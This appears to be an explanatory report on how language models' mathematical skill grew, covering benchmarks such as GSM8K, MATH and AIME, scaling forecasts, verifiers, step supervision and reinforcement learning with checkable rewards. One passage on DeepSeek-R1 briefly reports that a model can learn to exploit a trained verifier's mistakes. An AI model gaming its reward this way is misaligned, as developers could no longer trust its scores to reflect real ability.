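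The core scenarios contain almost no mathematics apart from some abstract algebra in MMLU, and the threshold is a poor guide to accuracy on GSM8K. None of the ten models in the survey known to have at least 50 billion parameters scored above 16%. Two models did better, but OpenAI had not published their sizes. One of them, text-davinci-002, scored 35.0%. If it has 175 billion parameters, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) presumed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then it is the same size as the larger OPT model, which scored 4.0%.

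Size was also a poor guide to scores on MATH. In the May 2023 list of HELM scores, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) had 14.1% and BLOOM (176 billion) had 4.3%. HELM's finding that larger models do better within a family is hard to see here too. OPT's score rose from 4.8% to 6.5% between the 66 and 175 billion parameter versions when they answered immediately, but fell from 2.9% to 2.6% when they wrote out their working. One family with scores near zero is weak evidence against the finding, but it can't be assumed to hold for mathematics.

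### The forecast of 10³⁵ parameters

A year before HELM, Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that larger models alone would not solve MATH. They based this on seven measurements:

| Model | Parameters | Mathematical training | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | Practice problems, then MATH | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | Practice problems, then MATH | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | Practice problems, then MATH | 6.4% |
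| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Practice problems, then MATH | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | MATH | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | None (examples in the prompt) | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | None (examples in the prompt) | 5.2% |

They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in the number of parameters $N$ adds the same number of percentage points:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10} N$$

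The paper does not give $a$ and $b$, but the smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce its result. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points while the size rose 15-fold, so

$$b = \frac{6.9 - 5.4}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 1.28, \qquad \log_{10} N = 8 + \frac{40 - 5.4}{1.28} \approx 35$$

A model would therefore need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, the score of the student who disliked mathematics. That is more than 10²³ times as many as the largest model in HELM has.

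An extrapolation this long is extremely sensitive to the points and the curve one chooses. The same method gives very different answers with other reasonable choices:

| Points used | Curve | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest GPT-2 | Straight line | 10³⁵ |
| All four GPT-2 models | Best-fitting straight line | 10³⁶ |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | Straight line | 10²⁹ |
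| Smallest and largest GPT-2 | Logistic (S-shaped) | 10¹⁹ |

A logistic curve is arguably more natural for a percentage, since it stays between 0 and 100. It lowers the requirement by a factor of 10¹⁶, to 10¹⁹ parameters, which is still far too many to build. The conclusion that increasing size alone was impractical was therefore much more reliable than the estimate of how many parameters were needed.

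The paper also gave some evidence that models could improve at mathematics without being larger. After training on the practice problems, the smallest GPT-2 model did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had trained only on MATH. The practice problems included over 100,000 from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million that the team generated with the software Mathematica.

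### How Minerva overtook the forecast

Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, reached 50.3% on MATH in June 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they continued training Google's general PaLM models, at three sizes, on a collection with 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They took care to preserve the formulas, which ordinary cleaning of web text can destroy.

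Minerva writes out its working, and its best scores also rely on self-consistency, which means generating many answers and choosing the most common one. This voting helps because correct attempts agree, while wrong ones tend to give many different answers. The table shows the effects of size, mathematical training and voting separately.

| Parameters | MATH: PaLM | MATH: Minerva | MATH: Minerva with voting | GSM8K: PaLM | GSM8K: Minerva | GSM8K: Minerva with voting |
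|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

With voting, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40% on MATH with about 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than the forecast required.

The trend for size had held, however. Extending the GPT-2 trend line to 540 billion parameters, the size of PaLM, gives an accuracy of about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The match is partly luck, since the GPT-2 models had trained on MATH and PaLM had not. The mistake was to assume that training data and the method of answering would stay the same while models grew. In 2021 there was little sign that written working would become useful, since the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote a solution before answering.

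Hendrycks and colleagues had said that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements", and voting might count as one. But Minerva kept PaLM's architecture, and Lewkowycz and colleagues considered its training data the main novelty.

Training on mathematical text mattered more than model size on MATH, but less on GSM8K. On MATH, it raised the largest model's score by 25 points, and the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM. On GSM8K, it added only 2 points at 540 billion parameters, while going from the smallest PaLM to the largest added 52. This may be because competition problems need techniques and notation that are rare in ordinary text, whereas school word problems mostly need careful reading and a few simple operations.

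### Forecasts of progress on MATH

Professional forecasters also did not anticipate Minerva's result. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts in August 2021 and published the outcome in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best score on 30 June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. They had not expected the best score to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly optimistic.

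The size of the miss was partly due to chance, because Google released Minerva's result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the published record was still 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But a longer-term forecast also looked too low. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the best score in 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast.

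One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that people had tried only a few models and methods on MATH by mid-2021, which was a reason to expect a wide range of outcomes. The reader's example was LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), the result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. This fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. He had correctly expected gains from larger models and better chains of thought, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His median for 2024 was 80.7%, and by early 2025 the best results were above 90%.

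Forecasting improved once people considered several sources of progress, though two forecasts by one person are not much of a track record.

### Written steps and model size

The clearest evidence that model size mattered in 2022 comes from an experiment on chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues tested models on GSM8K after giving them eight solved examples, with or without written working.

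| Model | Parameters | Immediate answer | With written steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.42 billion | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 billion | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | −1.9 |
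| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | Unknown | 19.7% | 63.1% | +43.4 |

All seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse with written steps than without them, and all the larger ones did better. (The GPT-3 sizes are presumed.) Increasing PaLM's size 67-fold added only 13 points when it answered immediately, but 53 when it wrote out steps first. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute before it answers, so it makes sense that size helped much more once models could write out intermediate results.

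Differences between families were still large. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored twice as much as LaMDA with 137 billion, although Google made both.

The larger models seem to have improved mostly in understanding. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM into 20 misunderstandings of the problem, 18 missing steps and 7 others, and the largest PaLM corrected a substantial portion of each kind. One problem involved cutting a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches and correctly answered 8.

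Arithmetic errors caused few of the remaining failures. Redoing the calculations in the largest PaLM model's solutions with a calculator raised its score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

When Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots before answering, the models scored about the same as when they answered immediately. This suggests that the extra computation from writing more text helps only if the text records something the model can build on.

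### Whether the improvement was sudden

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example in which accuracy on one benchmark was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

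Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. In a passage that *Emergence* (2025) quotes, they argued that smoother metrics reveal "smooth, continuous predictable changes". For example, if an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, its exact-match score is $p^5$. If $p$ rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Compounding errors in a long chain of thought have the same effect.

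The metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance during training on two sets of multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only after a tipping point, even when the paper replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct option.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) took models trained to add and tested them on numbers of lengths not seen in training. The models' results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous metric. Whether growth in ability looks sudden or smooth can therefore depend on the random seed, the number that initializes the random choices in training.

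The GSM8K results in the table don't settle the dispute. PaLM's scores with written steps rise by 26 points and then 27 as the model becomes about eight or nine times larger each time, which is close to a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3's scores appear to jump from 2.4% to 46.9%, but the second model is 26 times larger than the first, with no measurement in between. Either way, the largest models were much better at these problems. The dispute matters more for forecasting, since people might have foreseen the improvement with a smooth measure.

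### Smaller models and the four kinds of scale

"Scale" can mean parameters, training data, training compute or the compute spent while answering. Two common approximations connect them:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

$$\text{answering compute} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens written}$$

If a developer trains a small and a large model on the same text, the large one also gets more training compute, so comparing them cannot show whether size or compute helped. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and Liang and colleagues had too little information about training compute to analyse it.

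*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) compared versions of the open model OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters at many stages of training. On every task, including GSM8K, models with the same pre-training loss did about equally well, whatever their size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and a smaller model could match a larger one's loss by training for longer. The result suggests that extra parameters help mainly by lowering the loss, which more training can also do to some extent.

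The result may not hold across model families trained on different text. Liang and colleagues found that how well a model predicted The Pile, a large collection of English text, was a poor guide to its accuracy on other tasks. That comparison is less reliable because only some of the models they tested had trained on The Pile.

Using more computation to answer can also make up for some of a model's smaller size, but it takes a lot. With 256 answers per problem, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% on MATH, against 33.6% for the largest version with one answer. If all solutions are equally long, those 256 answers take about 30 times as much computation as the single answer. The smallest Minerva used about four times as much computation for its 256 answers as the largest did for one, but scored only 25.4%.

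In a 2026 experiment, a later 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 77.4% on GSM8K without voting. It beat the single-answer scores of the 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM (56.9%) and Minerva (58.8%), and nearly matched the 78.5% that Minerva scored with voting. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version had scored 4.1%, 73 points below the later model of the same size.

The small model wrote 694 tokens per problem on average. If PaLM's solutions took about 100 tokens, the small model used about a tenth of the largest PaLM's computation per answer, despite its long chain of thought. Most of its gain therefore came from training rather than from extra computation, although contamination may account for some of it, since GSM8K had been public for years.

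A model that needs relatively little memory can now score well on GSM8K. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *GSM8K* page, which tracks 86 models, ranked a 27-billion-parameter model second, behind one that scored 96.7%. The second-placed model is "ternary", which normally means that each parameter can take only three values, so it needs far less memory than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. The ranking is weak evidence that it rivals the strongest models, because some developers no longer report GSM8K scores.

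Large models also contributed to the success of small ones. The 8-billion-parameter model learned from solutions written by R1, a far larger model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked. The smaller model's score shows that a small model can solve school problems, but not that a developer could have trained it to do so without first training a large one.

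## Whether training closes the gap

Google's Minerva showed in 2022 that extra training on mathematical text could raise a model's MATH score more than making the model larger did. Developers have also trained models to imitate good answers, to choose among many attempts, and to earn rewards for correct answers. Training with rewards produced very large gains on contest problems. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new mathematics or makes it better at using what it has already learned.

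### Instruction tuning and code

Liang and colleagues gave instruction tuning much of the credit for the best results in HELM. Text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model were the only instruction-tuned models in the survey, apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, and both ranked in the top three on the core scenarios.

The mathematics results do not fit this explanation. Anthropic's model did badly on GSM8K, while code-davinci-002, which had no instruction tuning, came first.

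*Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), citing OpenAI's index of its models, reports that OpenAI built one of the two leaders in mathematics, text-davinci-002, from the other, code-davinci-002. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports the same. According to a comment on the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which summarises OpenAI's description, OpenAI did this by training code-davinci-002 further on answers written by people and on model-written answers that human raters had given 7 out of 7.

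HELM therefore tested what was probably the same strong model before and after instruction tuning, and its GSM8K score was 17 points lower afterwards. Wei and colleagues found a similar drop, from 63.1% to 46.9%. Instruction tuning may have reduced the model's mathematical skill, or made it worse at following the pattern of worked examples. The tuned model's successor, text-davinci-003, seems to have recovered much of the loss, since it came within about six points of code-davinci-002 in the May 2023 list.

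These results don't show that code made the difference either, since the smaller code model in HELM did poorly. The larger model may have benefited from its size, its other training data or a longer training run. HELM compared finished models, so it could not separate these causes. To do that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without code, then apply instruction tuning to both.

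### Verifiers

In the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues let a model make many attempts at a problem and trained a second model, called a verifier, to choose among them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model, the generator, on GSM8K's worked solutions.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer.
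3. Train the verifier to predict the probability that a given solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, generate 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier rates highest.

With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had trained on the same solutions but made only one attempt. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But if all solutions are equally long, the smaller model and its verifier need about seven times as much computation to write and rate 100 solutions as the larger model needs to write one.

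On the kennel problem, the larger model without a verifier answered 56, while the smaller model with one returned a sound solution and the correct answer, 147. (Cobbe and colleagues chose their printed examples partly for variety, so one success says little about the average.)

A verifier can give a wrong solution a high score. The 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose with the number of attempts per problem up to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse signs of quality. Its training data labelled solutions only by their final answers, so solutions that reached the right answer by luck were counted as correct.

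### Marking each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI tried a more informative kind of feedback by paying people to judge every step of a solution. One problem in the paper asks for the numerator $x$ of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has the denominator $3x - 7$. A correct solution goes from $5x = 2(3x - 7)$ to $5x = 6x - 14$ and then to $x = 14$. If a model got the first two lines right but then wrote $x = 7$, checking the final answer would show only that the solution was wrong, while judging each step would also show that the error was in the last line.

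The labellers gave 800,000 labels to 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. To make the most of the labellers' time, the team favoured solutions with wrong answers that its current verifier rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient for training.

The resulting verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. If three steps have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30, the solution scores 0.28, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The verifier chose from up to 1,860 attempts per problem and picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems kept out of its training data.

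Lightman and colleagues also tested their methods on exams newer than GPT-4's training data, which makes contamination unlikely. The model made 100 attempts at each question.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Verifier trained on final answers | Verifier trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
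| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Both verifiers did much better than voting on the contest questions. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, which often happens on hard problems. A verifier can pick out a correct solution even if it appears only once. The verifier trained on steps scored highest on every exam, though its lead on the contests was only about three questions.

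The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so the table does not isolate the effect of step supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large verifier in place of human labellers. Step supervision gave better results at every amount of training data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference on grade-school problems, using a weaker model and less human feedback.

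Expert labels for step supervision are slow and expensive to collect, as *MM-PRM* (2025) notes, so later researchers automated the labeling. They had a model continue from each step many times and scored the step by the share of continuations that reached the right answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. The verifiers also may not transfer well. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Researchers still use step scores, and *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses them to decide where a model should start rewriting a solution.

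### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Verifiers help to choose a solution but leave the model that writes the solutions unchanged. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains that model directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

1. Give the model a problem and sample a group of solutions.
2. Check each final answer with a program and assign a reward, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.
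3. Compute each solution's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. Update the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For a solution with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

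If a model answers the kennel problem four times and gets it right once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | What went wrong | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Nothing | 1 | +1.73 |
| 56 | Counted one dog of each breed | 0 | −0.58 |
| 21 | Stopped after one day's food | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 | Left out the bulldogs and the week | 0 | −0.58 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first solution and lowers the probability of those in the other three, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. The solution that gives 21 is missing its last step but is otherwise correct, yet it gets the same penalty as the other two. Over many problems, steps that tend to lead to correct answers should still become more probable.

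If the model had got three of the four right, each correct answer would have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the strongest effect. If all four answers were right or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing about correctness from the problem, so the useful training problems are those the model solves some of the time.

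DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this to its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without a separate earlier stage of training on worked solutions. Training used 16 solutions per problem and 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training limited the size of each update and how far the model could drift from an earlier version of itself.

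The team avoided using a trained verifier to assign rewards because it had found that a model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes during long training. Cobbe and colleagues saw a less serious form of this problem after 400 attempts. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to fool than a trained verifier.

During training, the model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. At one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. Longer solutions and checking both help with long calculations, so it makes sense that rewarding correct answers would encourage them.

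### Contest scores before and after

Scores on the AIME show the size of the change. *DeepSeek-R1* gives before-and-after scores for the 2024 exam, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1, its first reasoning model, with GPT-4o.

| Model | One answer | Most common of several answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, before training | 15.6% | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after training | 77.9% | 86.7% (of 16) |
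| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (of 64) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (of 64) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (of 64) |

DeepSeek's comparison is more informative because it follows one model through training. OpenAI did not say that it had built o1 from GPT-4o, so other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap in their scores. The exact figures are also uncertain. OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o 12% in one place and 9.3% in another. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of DeepSeek's paper reported 71.0% for R1-Zero. Despite these uncertainties, scores rose several-fold.

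OpenAI also had o1 make 1,000 attempts at each problem and ranked the attempts with a trained scoring model, which raised its result to 93%. Choosing among solutions can therefore still help after reinforcement learning.

Later models score close to the maximum on the exam, and the best has a perfect score on Epoch AI's mock version. For problems of this kind, training has removed the absolute weakness that HELM found in 2022.

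### Whether the training adds ability

A model could improve in this way by learning new mathematics, or by producing more reliably the solutions it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

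$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An invented test with two problems shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled this model's ordinary score but removed its small chance of solving problem B.

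Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. On six mathematics tests, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had similarly found that training their generator for longer improved its single answers but reduced the variety of its solutions.

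Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning ability came from the base model and was limited by it.

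Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. DeepSeek's own results also favoured distillation for smaller models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after distillation and 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning. Small models can evidently learn methods that they rarely or never find on their own.

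Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives too much credit for guessing. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. Wen and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

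They also offered a proof of why training should improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p_c$ of the model's solutions have correct reasoning, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantages are

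$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{faulty reasoning: } -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts ($p_c$), it might reach the right answer in 90% of those attempts ($\alpha$) and 30% of the rest ($\beta$). GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can reward each attempt for its final answer alone and score it relative to other attempts at the same problem. With these figures, the expected score is +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for incorrect reasoning. Training favours correct reasoning on average, even though it also rewards some lucky guesses.

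However, the proof shows only that correct reasoning becomes more common once the model has produced some. This does not refute Yue and colleagues, because training cannot reinforce correct reasoning that the model never samples. The experiment is the stronger part of the reply, though its judge model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and might favour solutions in a similar style. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found it reliable.

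Other replies concern the length and variety of training. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL study by Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after training but also some loss in pass@k. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. Another group reported gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, particularly on recent programming problems that a model is unlikely to solve by guessing. The dispute continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whose full title claims that such training can take a model beyond its base.

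The evidence from 2025 suggests that in models of up to 32 billion parameters, much of the gain came from making existing abilities more reliable. Some of it may have come from learning the answer format, because the base models, which Yue and colleagues gave no solved examples, often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. DeepSeek likewise thought that its base model's training data contained a great deal of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could pick out the best of it. None of this shows that larger models with longer training face the same limit.

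The distinction matters less to a person who asks a question once. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty is of little use without a way to recognise the right answer, so training it to succeed nine times in ten closes the gap in practice.

### Random rewards and contamination

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of training with rewards, describes a finding that random and even incorrect rewards could work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. This finding casts doubt on some of the experiments above.

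A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. If it improves a model's mathematics score, the training must be drawing out something the model could already do. Contamination is one possible explanation, since a model that had memorised some answers might need only a slight change in how it writes to reproduce them. Training might also strengthen a generally useful habit, such as setting out each step. Testing the model on new problems could help distinguish these explanations, because only a better habit would improve its score there.

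Either way, a higher score for one of these models on an old public test is weak evidence that it learned mathematics from the rewards. This also matters for the dispute over pass@k, because Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both relied heavily on Qwen2.5. A base model that had memorised some answers would have a good chance of recalling them in hundreds of attempts, and would seem more capable than it was. However, the random-reward finding applies only to some models, and R1-Zero started from a different one.

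### Calculators and programs

A model can also use software for its arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to mark calculations as they wrote them. When a model wrote a marked expression such as 21 × 7 =, a program calculated the result and inserted 147, instead of letting the model generate the answer.

This removes mistakes in arithmetic but not mistakes in choosing what to calculate. In one problem used by Cobbe and colleagues, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, and 100 books cost $500. Each school gets $9,000, enough for 1,800 books. Cobbe and colleagues printed answers from four systems, all of which divided 27,000 by 500 and got 54. The division was right, but 54 is the number of batches of 100 books, and none of the systems used it that way. Their final answers were 18, 18, 162 and 500.

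A calculator adds little for a model that already does most of its arithmetic correctly, as Wei and colleagues found with the largest PaLM model. StarCoderBase gained more from writing programs for a computer to run, which more than doubled its GSM8K score. A program can carry out a whole solution rather than a single operation, and a model trained on code may express solutions more easily in that form.

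The original DeepSeek-R1 could not use a calculator or any other tool, so its contest scores came from written reasoning alone. Tools can still shorten the work and prevent mistakes, but a model no longer needs them to do well in school competitions.

### Effects on other abilities

Training on mathematics could plausibly damage a model's other skills. R1-Zero, the clearest example of a model with such problems, mixed English and Chinese in its working, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general question answering. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 83.3% for the finished DeepSeek-R1, which had further training on ordinary conversations and human preferences.

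Reinforcement learning itself seems to have done little harm, however. While developing R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The scores before and after this second stage show its effect more directly:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | +15.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 17.8% | 28.2% | +10.4 |
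| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 74.1% | 83.8% | +9.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5% | 63.5% | +6.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.1% | 70.7% | +4.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.7% | 72.0% | +0.3 |
| Quality of chat answers (ArenaHard) | 77.0% | 73.2% | −3.8 |

Most scores in the table rose, and the only one that fell was for chat. The improvement in factual answers is partly a recovery, since R1-Zero had already scored 30.3% on that test. DeepSeek also trained on programming and logic problems, so the gains cannot be attributed to mathematics alone.

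OpenAI's results are similar. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and it answered 64.7% of graduate-level chemistry questions correctly, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview's answers in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some tasks that depended mainly on language.

This pattern probably reflects how easy it is to check an answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the standard method as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check whether the model has succeeded. No simple program can mark an essay this way. Mathematics was a weak point for the models of 2022, but it is unusually well suited to this kind of training and may have become a relative strength as a result.

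Training for other purposes can also reduce a model's mathematical skill, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. Training on DeepSeek's readable examples made the model much better at following instructions, but it then scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Later training raised its AIME score to 79.8%, but on the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad the finished model scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%.

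## Results on altered and newly written problems

By mid-2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, but contamination may have raised those scores. Researchers have tried to separate ability from familiarity with the test by writing new problems to match the old ones, altering old problems, and testing models on contests soon after they take place.

### New problems matched to GSM8K

The data-labelling company Scale AI commissioned a new set of school word problems called GSM1k. As Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with about the same number of steps, without help from a language model. In one GSM1k problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24 from selling them. The solver must find the selling price per share,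 which is $44.

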